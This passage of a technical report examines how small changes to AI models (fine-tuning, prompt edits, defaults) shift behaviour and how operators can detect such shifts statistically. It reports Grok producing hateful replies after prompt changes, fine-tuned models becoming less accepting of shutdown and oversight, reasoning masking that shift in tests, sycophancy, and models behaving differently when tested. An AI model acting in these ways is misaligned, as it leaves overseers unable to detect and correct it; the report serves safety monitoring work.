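Developers can try to keep training away from harmful directions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, start from the difference between a safety-trained model and the base model it came from, which they call the alignment direction. They found that a model could move a long way in this direction and stay safe, but quickly lost its safety when it moved in harmful directions, which were nearly perpendicular to it. AsFT adds a penalty to the training loss,

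loss = task loss + λ‖Δ⊥‖²,

where Δ⊥ is the part of the update perpendicular to the alignment direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In one test of AsFT, Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 10% of which were harmful. The model gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of malicious requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% after AsFT, with the same accuracy on the intended task. When 20% of the examples were harmful, AsFT reduced unsafe answers from 46.8% to 6.0% and lowered accuracy by one point. AsFT had little benefit when none of the examples were harmful, because ordinary fine-tuning then led to only 2.4% unsafe answers. All these runs used LoRA.

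Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the idea that particular directions of weight change are specific to safety. They identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, each with 1 to 7 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. This made the mathematics update more useful and the harmful update more harmful than keeping the part that lay in random directions. Any training seems to have a strong effect in the main directions.

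Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay in the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. Removing the main directions reduced harmfulness no faster than removing random ones, and it reduced mathematical ability more.

This is compatible with the evidence that refusals depend on a small number of directions, because other abilities may depend on the same ones. It is harder to reconcile with AsFT, which made models safer with almost no loss of accuracy. Timing may explain part of the difference, because AsFT applies its penalty during training, when the model can still learn the task another way, while Ponkshe and colleagues remove parts of a finished update. The penalty may also help simply by keeping the update small. AsFT's results are a good reason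 to try the method, but they don't establish that its chosen direction separates safe updates from harmful ones.

### Certifying a region of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, take a different approach. They look for a region around the current weights in which every possible model meets a stated requirement. They call it a locally invariant domain. If φ(θ′) is the average rate of failure of a model with weights θ′, and δ is the highest acceptable rate, a connected region T around the current weights qualifies if

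φ(θ′) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

This region is the safe operating envelope for one response, with the weights as the settings. If the current weights meet the requirement, a region containing only those weights qualifies, but it allows no updates. The researchers therefore look for the largest region they can certify.

To make the search practical, the method uses boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. It calculates the range of outputs that any weights in the box could produce. Suppose a network multiplies an input of 2 by one weight and then by another, and both weights can be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The first result lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the second between 1.62 and 2.42. If the worst output in the range still meets the requirement, so does every model in the box. An optimisation algorithm then enlarges the box while ensuring that the worst output still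 meets the requirement. Checking a box takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

Once the box exists, the operator can use any data and any training method. If training moves a weight to 1.3 when its limits are 0.9 and 1.1, the operator sets it to 1.1. This step, called projection, keeps the model inside the certified region however badly the training goes.

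When a model has to keep several abilities, the operator computes a box for each and keeps the weights where the boxes overlap. If the second box allows the same weight to lie between 1.0 and 1.2, only values from 1.0 to 1.1 remain. Each additional ability can shrink the overlap, and eventually the model may have no room left to learn. Keeping some old data helps, because the operator can then compute a new box around the latest weights instead of using the overlap of old ones.

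The certificate also has to allow for sampling error, since the operator tests the requirement on a finite number of examples. For a failure rate estimated from N independent examples, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require a margin of

√(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where β is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 examples and a β of 1%, the margin is 4.8 percentage points. In the earlier example of a model with 0.4% harmful answers and a limit of 1%, the operator has only 0.6 points to spare, so it would need about 64,000 examples even before allowing the weights to move at all.

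The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, with a small network that learned five pairs of digits one after another. The method preserved accuracy on earlier digits about as well as established methods did, and unlike most of them it also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. For photographs, they used a larger network but updated only a small part at the end. For hate speech and for sentiment in several languages, they trained a single layer on top of large language models whose own weights stayed fixed. The guarantees were useful in these tests, and accuracy on the new tasks was often close to that of ordinary methods. They have not certified updates to all the weights of a large language model.

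Depth is the main obstacle. The calculated range widens with each layer, partly because the method counts combinations of values that can't occur together. In a deep network, the calculated worst case for a small change to an early layer can therefore be far beyond anything the model would do. As a result, the algorithm allows almost no change to the early layers, and most of the permitted change is in the last layers.

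The findings of Ponkshe and colleagues don't undermine the guarantee, because the method never has to identify a safety direction. But they suggest that if safety and useful learning depend on the same directions, a region that protects the first will restrict the second. The digit experiments show how severe this restriction can be. In the hardest version of the task, accuracy on the second pair of digits averaged only 20% with an ordinary box. It rose to 73% when the researchers used a few examples of the next task to decide which weights to give the most room to move. A company that knows what it wants to teach a model next can therefore teach it much more under the same guarantee.

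Like any safe operating envelope, the certified region covers only the listed requirements and the conditions in which the operator tested them. For now, an operator could use the method for a filter built as a small layer on top of a fixed model. After retraining the model itself, the operator would still have to test its behaviour again, even if the weights had changed only slightly.

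## Small edits to prompts, defaults and code, and how they combine

A change to a model's weights can be measured as a distance, although that distance predicts behaviour badly. The nearest equivalent for a system prompt is the number of words changed, which is also a poor guide to an edit's effect. In April 2026 Anthropic added two sentences about length to Claude Code's system prompt, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. Three months later, Anthropic announced in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had removed over 80% of the same prompt for its more advanced models. In an interview that Willison published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Thariq Shihipar said that removing examples had been extremely helpful because the model was more creative without them.

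Even edits that don't change a prompt's meaning can affect a model's performance. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites earlier research in which changing a prompt's formatting moved scores on some tasks by up to 76 points. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models in a series are less sensitive to superficial changes. This offers little reassurance when the edit is a new instruction, because a model that follows instructions well should change its behaviour when they change.

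### Three changes to Claude Code

In its April 2026 account, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes, none of which touched the weights.

| Change | Dates | Sessions affected | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Those left at the default | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Those resumed after more than an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
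| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Those using the new prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to shorten long waits. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, so the tests detected the harm, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. A result for most tasks is also weak evidence about the hardest ones, where long reasoning probably matters most. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. They told Anthropic they would rather have better answers by default and choose lower effort for simple jobs, and the company reversed the change.

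The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. Anthropic's servers keep recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request in a conversation cheaper. After a long pause the cached text expires, and the servers must process the whole conversation again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said someone returning to a very long conversation could use up a significant part of their allowance with a single message. To avoid this, engineers meant to clear the old reasoning once after a long pause, but the code they released also cleared it on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and use tools oddly.

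This code had passed human and automated reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, which few tests simulate. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One, on how the servers queue messages, ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried public builds. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change with all the relevant code available, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

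The word limits were meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. They allowed 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic saw no loss on the evaluations it ran during several weeks of internal testing, and released the new prompt with the model. While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt to see the effect of each, and used a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed the 3% drop, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Instructions about manner can lower performance in other settings too. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) found that prompt components about behaviour, role and style were associated with lower accuracy, partly because the model sometimes prioritised style over the task.

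### Why the faults looked like a vague decline

A fault that severely affects a few users can barely change an average. Suppose 10% of sessions resume after a long break, and a bug raises the failure rate in those sessions from 10% to 30%. The overall failure rate rises only from 10% to 12%. If it normally moves by two points from week to week, the increase will probably go unnoticed.

The changes were also hard to trace because they affected different users on different dates. A user who kept the default effort and never took long breaks would have seen Claude Code decline on 4 March, recover on 7 April and decline again on 16 April. A user who had chosen high effort but often left sessions open over lunch would have seen the first decline on 26 March and the recovery on 10 April. Together, such reports don't point to a single date, and some users' experience contradicts whichever change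 an engineer suspects. Anthropic says that it had trouble at first telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

Outsiders had some success by looking at what the model did instead of how satisfied people were. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards making changes first. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms match. An operator could make such audits easier by storing the software version, prompt version, effort level and length of any pause with every complaint.

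### What removing one line can and can't find

An ablation removes one part of a system to measure what that part does. Ablating a new prompt can reveal faults that are missed when each addition is tested separately. Suppose two new lines do harm only when both are present. Each line passes when it is added to the old prompt by itself, but removing either one from the new prompt restores the old quality, so an ablation flags both.

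This may be what happened with the word limits, which Anthropic says did harm "in combination with other prompt changes". But the company had also switched to a broader set of evaluations, which alone could explain why it found the drop only on the second attempt.

Ablation fails in the opposite case, where either of two lines is enough to cause the harm. Removing either one leaves the other in place, so the score doesn't change and both seem harmless. Staff would have to remove them together to see the effect.

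Anthropic now runs broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and continues the ablations. A designated owner must also approve every edit. Even so, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison in July 2026 that the team does not have "complete confidence" that a given tweak improves the product. The team also keeps a different prompt for each model, because older models did better with the examples and newer ones do better without them. An edit's effect therefore depends on the model's weights, and a prompt that passed its tests with one model needs testing again with the next.

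Teams can rely less and less on someone foreseeing such combinations. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude now writes about 90% of Claude Code, and nobody on the team has a complete mental model of the code.

### Old instructions return to Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI published an explanation that week, which *groks instructies* reposts in full. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot had added a set of old instructions to its prompt. The language model had not changed. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

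Several of the eleven old instructions were routine, such as replying in the same language as the post. Through ablations, xAI identified three as the main causes. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The other two, under the heading "Formatting", told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, Grok then prioritized engaging replies over its values and continued in the tone of the thread, including any hate speech in it. In a thread about baseball, the two formatting instructions might have led only to friendly chat.

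*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) found that leaked system prompts consist mainly of operational instructions and contain much less about values or refusals. A reviewer who checks only the lines that mention values will skip most of a typical prompt, and in Grok's case would have skipped two of the three lines at fault.

xAI says that it tests each new model alone and then tests it again inside Grok, with the prompt and tools attached. Its statement leaves open whether the code update went through these tests. In May 2025, after someone made an unauthorised edit that had Grok bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI had promised that employees could no longer change the prompt without review. A rule about editing the prompt does not necessarily catch a code change that adds text to it.

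Outsiders doubted that the old instructions fully explained Grok's behaviour. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to an edit that xAI had made openly over the weekend of 4 July but didn't mention in its explanation. The edit instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. By the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) was reporting complaints about it in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. Musk blamed Grok for being too compliant with users, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) noted that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a group of US senators and representatives saw a pattern of such incidents. They asked whether tests before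 the May and July updates had shown any warning signs and, if so, why xAI had released the updates anyway.

The computer scientist Talia Ringer suspected that the antisemitic posts came from an early release of Grok 4, the next model, and expected that xAI would have to retrain it, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. xAI's explanation seems more likely, because the company says that no other service using its models was affected, and later tests showed how much the prompt alone could change Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July, changes to the prompt had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although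 Grok still leaned left on subjects such as abortion.

The weekend edit and the old instructions could both have contributed, each worsening the other's effect. To find out, xAI would have had to test Grok with neither, with each alone and with both, and it has published no such comparison.

Deleting the instructions did not undo all the effects of the incident. Willison (2025) quotes a later xAI statement about Grok 4, which has no surname and, when users asked for one, searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The incident had changed what the next version would find online, and restoring an earlier prompt could not reverse that.

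### Testing two edits together

Suppose an operator wants to add a line that invites blunt opinions and another that tells the model to match the user's tone. The limit is 10 hateful replies per 10,000. These figures are invented:

| Hateful replies per 10,000 | No tone line | Tone line |
|---|---|---|
| No blunt line | 2 | 5 |
| Blunt line | 4 | 60 |

An operator who tests each line separately finds that one adds 2 replies and the other adds 3. Adding these to the starting rate of 2 gives a prediction of 7 for the new prompt, which is within the limit, but the true figure is 60. More data on the single edits would not correct the prediction, because the harm appears only when the edits are combined, and the operator never tested them together. OpenAI's candidate changes to GPT-4o in April 2025 had also looked beneficial individually.

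A factorial design, as in EVOP, runs all four versions. It shows that the blunt line adds 2 hateful replies without the tone line and 55 with it. The interaction is half the difference between these, or 26.5. Researchers already test prompts this way. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) varies one instruction, which favours either truth or appeasement, and four features of the user's wording. It tests all 32 combinations and measures deference and factual accuracy, which an operator looking for flattery would want to measure.

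### The cost of testing every combination

Testing every combination of ten on-off settings takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions. Every conversation provides evidence about all ten settings at once, so the test doesn't need 1,024 times as many conversations. With 20 conversations per version, or 20,480 in total, the operator can compare 10,240 conversations that have a given setting on with 10,240 that have it off. Any three settings are all on in 2,560 conversations. If those three settings jointly cause harm in 1% of those conversations, the test should produce about 26 harmful ones.

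A fault that needs one exact combination of all ten settings is harder to detect. Only 20 conversations use that combination, and with a harm rate of 1%, there is an 82% chance that none of them will be harmful. Building the versions can also take a lot of work. A program can quickly assemble 1,024 prompts, but all 1,024 combinations of code changes have to run, and some of the changes may be incompatible.

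A fractional design that tests 32 of the 1,024 versions gives the operator 32 averages, which are enough to estimate 32 quantities. One is the overall average and ten are the effects of the single settings, leaving 21 for the interactions between the 45 possible pairs. Several pairs must therefore share an estimate, and the operator can't tell from the data which of them is responsible. As *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) explains, analysts justify such designs by assuming that the interactions they can't separate are negligible and that only a few effects matter.

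Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used a fractional design to test four additions to a coding agent: a document search, a notes file, a tool for checking the output, and a rule that blocks the agent from finishing until the output passes. They ran 8 of the 16 possible combinations, three times each. The document search was meant to help, but it lowered the average score on the easier tasks by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three additions changed that score by about 0.01 at most. The paper's averages also imply an interaction of −0.010 between the document search and the blocking rule, but this is small enough to be noise, and the design could not distinguish it from an interaction between the notes file and the checking tool.

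As the number of possible edits grows, more combinations go untested. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, screened 15 prompt components for their effect on a model's answers to school mathematics problems. They put three components in each prompt and tested 21 of the 455 possible prompts. Each prompt contains three pairs of components, so the experiment covered at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, leaving at least 42 untested. If one of those pairs is dangerous, users may encounter the problem before developers do.

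An operator can limit this risk by testing every combination of the few edits due for release together, testing a fraction of the combinations of the other edits, and always testing the exact version that users will get. The tests also have to vary the conditions of use. Anthropic could have tested all eight combinations of its three changes and still missed the deleted reasoning, unless it had left some of the test sessions idle for an hour.

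## Detecting a small shift in behaviour against noise

Even an operator that tests the exact version its users will get has to decide whether a slightly lower score is a real change or noise. The third premise of the argument for small steps is that operators can detect a harmful shift early. The more answers they need to distinguish the shift from noise, the later they will detect it.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

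Suppose an approved version passes 70% of an evaluation's tasks, and the operator wants to notice if a new version passes only 67%. A pass-or-fail result with pass rate p has variance p(1 − p). As in the plant trials, an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level requires a true difference of 2.80 standard errors. If each version answers its own random sample of n tasks, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03²,

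or about 3,750 tasks per version. A drop of one point would take about 33,000.

The operator can do better by giving both versions the same tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's 1947 test, which counts only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails, because the rest are no evidence about which version is better. If the versions are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the version that passes each of these tasks.

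Suppose the old and new versions answer the same 1,000 tasks. The old one passes 700 and the new one 670. They disagree on 100 tasks, of which only the old version passes 65 and only the new version passes 35. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either version, the old one would win at least 65 of them about 0.2% of the time, so the drop is very unlikely to be noise. If each version had instead answered a separate sample of 1,000 tasks, the same drop would be only 1.4 standard errors.

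| Share of tasks on which the versions disagree | Tasks needed to detect a 3-point drop |
|---|---|
| 43% (unrelated answers) | 3,750 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 10% | 870 |
| 5% | 440 |

A lightly changed version usually agrees with the old one on most tasks, which partly offsets the difficulty of detecting small effects. But some disagreement remains however small the change. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged Llama model, in some cases on different software or hardware, rounding errors alone changed its result on 1.3% to 2.8% of tasks. Random sampling of answers adds much more disagreement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that two runs of a small Qwen model gave the same pass-or-fail result on only 31 of 40 hard problems.

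Kübler and colleagues detected a drop as small as 0.3 points, on about 20,000 tasks, when a 70-billion-weight Llama model stored some intermediate values less precisely. The evidence for this drop is weaker than it looks, because they ran three forms of the test and flagged a model if any of them gave a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Accepting any of three tests can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. For this model, the lowest figure was 2.5%, and one of the three tests missed the 5% threshold.

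Another suggestion is to drop tasks whose result never changes, which nearly halved a test of 12,000 questions while keeping most of the disagreements. An operator should be wary of doing this with safety tests, because the requests a model currently always refuses are the ones that would reveal a sudden collapse in refusals.

Averaging several answers to each question also reduces noise. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paired comparison on 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Averaging can't remove the noise from the choice of questions, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this noise is usually smaller than the noise from variation between answers to the same question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing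 and averaging together reduced the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Related questions measure a model's performance less precisely than the same number of unrelated ones. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to having about a ninth as many unrelated questions.

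### Showing that a change is small enough

With 50 tasks per version, an operator would detect the drop from 70% to 67% about 6% of the time, hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm about two identical versions. If the operator releases any version that shows no significant difference, a worse version is more likely to be released when the test is small.

An equivalence test assumes that the new version differs too much from the old one unless the data show otherwise. The operator sets a margin in advance, and the version passes only if the data rule out a difference larger than that margin in either direction. In the usual procedure, this means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure tests each direction separately at the 5% level. The table applies both kinds of test to invented results, with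 a margin of 3 points.

| Measured change | Standard error | Difference found? | Shown to be within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | No | No |
| −1 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| −1 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| −4 | 0.4 | Yes | No |

The result in the top row is inconclusive, though a company could easily report it as "no change". The third row describes a real but tolerable drop, similar to the language gaps in *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean. Four models did detectably better in one language than in the other, but by at most 4.8 points, and the margin was 10. That margin may suit a comparison of translated puzzles, but it would be far too loose for harmful answers, where the operator should derive the margin from the distance to the safety limit.

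A non-inferiority test checks only that the new version isn't worse by more than the margin. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether AI judges can replace human ones. In its simulations, AI judges that were better than the humans passed a non-inferiority test 98% of the time and an equivalence test 3% of the time. Non-inferiority is the natural choice for a rate of harmful answers, since a fall in that rate is welcome. Equivalence suits a rate that can be too high or too low, such as how often a model refuses borderline medical questions.

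Showing equivalence requires more tasks than showing non-inferiority. If two versions both pass 70% of tasks and are tested on separate samples, having an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority within 3 points requires about 2,900 tasks per version, while equivalence requires about 4,000. If the new version is actually one point worse, non-inferiority requires about 6,600, because only two points of the margin are left.

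*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support instead of fixing one beforehand. This is informative for readers, but an operator who chooses the margin after seeing the results can approve almost any change.

### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Sometimes the new version produces no harmful answers at all. If the true rate is π, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives

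π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If no harmful cases occur in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Medical researchers have discussed this "rule of three" since at least 1975. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used it in its plan to study a painkiller that might damage the liver. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000.

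To rule out a rate of one harmful answer in 100,000, an operator needs about 300,000 clean trials. Even a version that meets the limit may not pass this test. If its true rate is one in 200,000, the chance of 300,000 clean trials is only 22%. Telling apart two versions with rates of one and two in 100,000 is harder still, and takes about 2.4 million conversations per version.

A large service has that many conversations within days, but by then its users have received the harmful answers. Before release, a company can use a program to generate 300,000 test requests. If the program builds them from only 300 templates, though, they may provide little more information than 300 independent trials.

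*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thorough the detection was. The same question applies to an automatic judge. If a judge catches only half of all harmful answers, detecting none in n answers is consistent with a true rate of up to 6/n instead of 3/n.

### Looking more than once

An operator watching results arrive will want to stop as soon as something looks wrong, but each check at the 5% significance level is another chance for noise to cause a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* lists the chance of at least one false alarm when two treatments are identical.

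| Looks at the data | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Anyone who repeats an ordinary significance test indefinitely as data arrive is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, therefore call such tests "wholly unreliable" for people who watch an A/B test continuously and act on what they see.

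If the operator knows how many times it will check the results, it can set a stricter threshold for the early checks. This requires only a slightly larger sample. In an example from *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early check raised the maximum sample from 500 to at most 519 per version.

Open-ended monitoring needs a different method, and one option is to treat the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the new version is worse. If the versions are equally good, the odds are fair and the gambler can't expect to gain. The chance of the money reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. The operator can therefore check after every answer and raise an alarm at 20 units, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

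In the paired example above, suppose the gambler stakes 30% of the money on each disagreement. The money grows by a factor of 1.3 when only the old version passes and shrinks by a factor of 0.7 when only the new one does. After all 100 disagreements the gambler has

1.3⁶⁵ × 0.7³⁵ ≈ 97 units.

If the disagreements arrive in steady proportion, the alarm sounds after about 66 of them, or roughly 660 tasks. If they split 50 to 50, the gambler ends with less than 0.01 units. However, a single test planned in advance has a better chance than this method of detecting a shift with the same number of tasks.

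Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used such a test on toxic language. They trained a small neural network on the results so far to choose each bet, and charged the gambler a small amount every round so that shifts within a stated tolerance would not trigger an alarm. With no tolerance, the test detected the least altered of several deliberately corrupted Llama models almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and false alarms stayed below 5%. The test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as behaviour triggered by a hidden phrase that ordinary prompts never contain.

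*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports that ordinary tests, applied repeatedly, raised false alarms on 67% to 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for a betting test. When Li made a simulated product mildly worse on only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, but separate monitors for each topic did. The Claude Code bug that affected only resumed sessions was hard to see in averages for the same reason.

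Outsiders can run a cheaper kind of monitoring. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of the probabilities that 189 commercial model services gave to a single next token, and reports 37 suspected unannounced changes in just over four months. Such a check can show that a provider has probably changed something, but not whether behaviour has got worse, so a detected change is a good reason to repeat the safety tests.

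### Kaplan's test with known doses of harmful data

In October 2026 Kaplan combined several of these ideas to measure changes in a model's dispositions, such as whether it accepts being shut down. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't. The training data covered 6,000 medical questions, and the share of subtly harmful answers varied from none to all. Kaplan compared each fine-tuned model with its counterpart trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

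The test questions came in three sets. The first tested whether the model would turn down more resources or influence than its task needed, and the second concerned human oversight. Each of these sets had 30 questions, with six wordings of each question. The third set had 35 plainly harmful requests. A larger Llama model classified the answers.

Kaplan first ran a null test in which every model answered every question twice. Nothing had changed between rounds, so any difference was noise. On the self-interest questions, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, which is what chance predicts. The classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the noise, and the models' own randomness caused most of the rest, so adding questions would improve precision far more than improving the classifier.

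The smallest detectable shift in self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. All of these are much larger than a safety margin of 0.6 points, so a shift could exceed the margin without being detected.

The table shows how far the share of acceptable answers on self-interest moved, in percentage points.

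| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen with reasoning | Qwen without reasoning | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the training answers were harmful, but the behaviour of the same weights shifted steadily with reasoning off. An operator that ran an equivalence test only with reasoning on would have missed this. At 75% harmful data, Kaplan could bound the shift at 2.9 points, well within a 5-point margin. That bound was correct with reasoning on, but the shift was 30 points with reasoning off.

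A little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the shift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Kaplan found that the model reasoned its way to a bad answer and then gave a good one in under 2% of replies. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide part of the shift, which fits the first explanation, but this result is less certain.

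Readings of Qwen's internal activations also moved as the share of harmful training data rose, reaching 71% of their full shift at 75% harmful data. An operator couldn't rely on these readings alone, because training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content did.

The gap between reasoning on and off is too large to be noise, and Kaplan found it on held-out medical questions as well. The point at which the shift became detectable is less certain, because it depends on single training runs at 90%, 95% and 99%, and readings from different servers varied by up to 3 points. Kaplan also discarded replies that hit the length limit before reaching an answer, which may have hidden some of the shift. The study covered only chat, three kinds of behaviour and deliberate fine-tuning of two small models. It is unknown whether reasoning hides as much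 in a large commercial model after an ordinary update. Testing at every reasoning setting available to users is an easy precaution.

### Errors that remain with any amount of data

More data won't reveal a shift in a behaviour that nobody measures, and an overall score can hide a shift in one that is measured. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can also pass any number of tests and still be unsafe in use.

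An AI judge adds errors of its own. Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't need to be more capable than the model it rates, because errors that are the same before and after a change cancel out in the comparison. This is true of a constant bias, such as scoring everything half a point too high, but a constant miss rate makes the measured change smaller than the real one. Kaplan's classifier for medical advice recognised 77% of answers known to be harmful, so a true rise of 10 percentage points in harmful answers would appear as 7.7. If an update causes a kind of harm that the judge never recognises, the measured change is zero.

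The judge can also change between the two measurements, since it is often a commercial model that its provider updates. Li checks for this with a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores some of them at regular intervals. Because the answers and human scores stay the same, any shift in the judge's scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, average scores moved by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 fixed answers, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 answers and less frequent checks, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

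## Staged rollout: limiting how many people a change reaches

Tests before release will miss some harmful changes. The fourth premise of the argument for small steps is that operators can limit how many people such a change reaches and reverse it. In a staged rollout, they release a change to a growing share of users and decide at each stage whether to continue, stop or reverse the rollout.

A staged rollout limits how many people get a change, but doesn't weaken its effect on each of them. A chatbot that encourages reckless decisions affects a user in a 1% rollout as much as it would in a full release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a 1% rollout would still have reached 5 million people.

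In AI, "staged release" first meant publishing increasingly powerful versions of a model, each open to everyone. The post *Staged release* describes how OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, starting with a version of 124 million weights and ending with one of 1.5 billion. Nobody can roll back weights that people have already downloaded. Withholding weights also gives only temporary control, since OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* mentions more than five groups that had replicated the model in the meantime. The methods below are for models that stay on the operator's own servers.

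### Shadow tests, canaries and A/B tests

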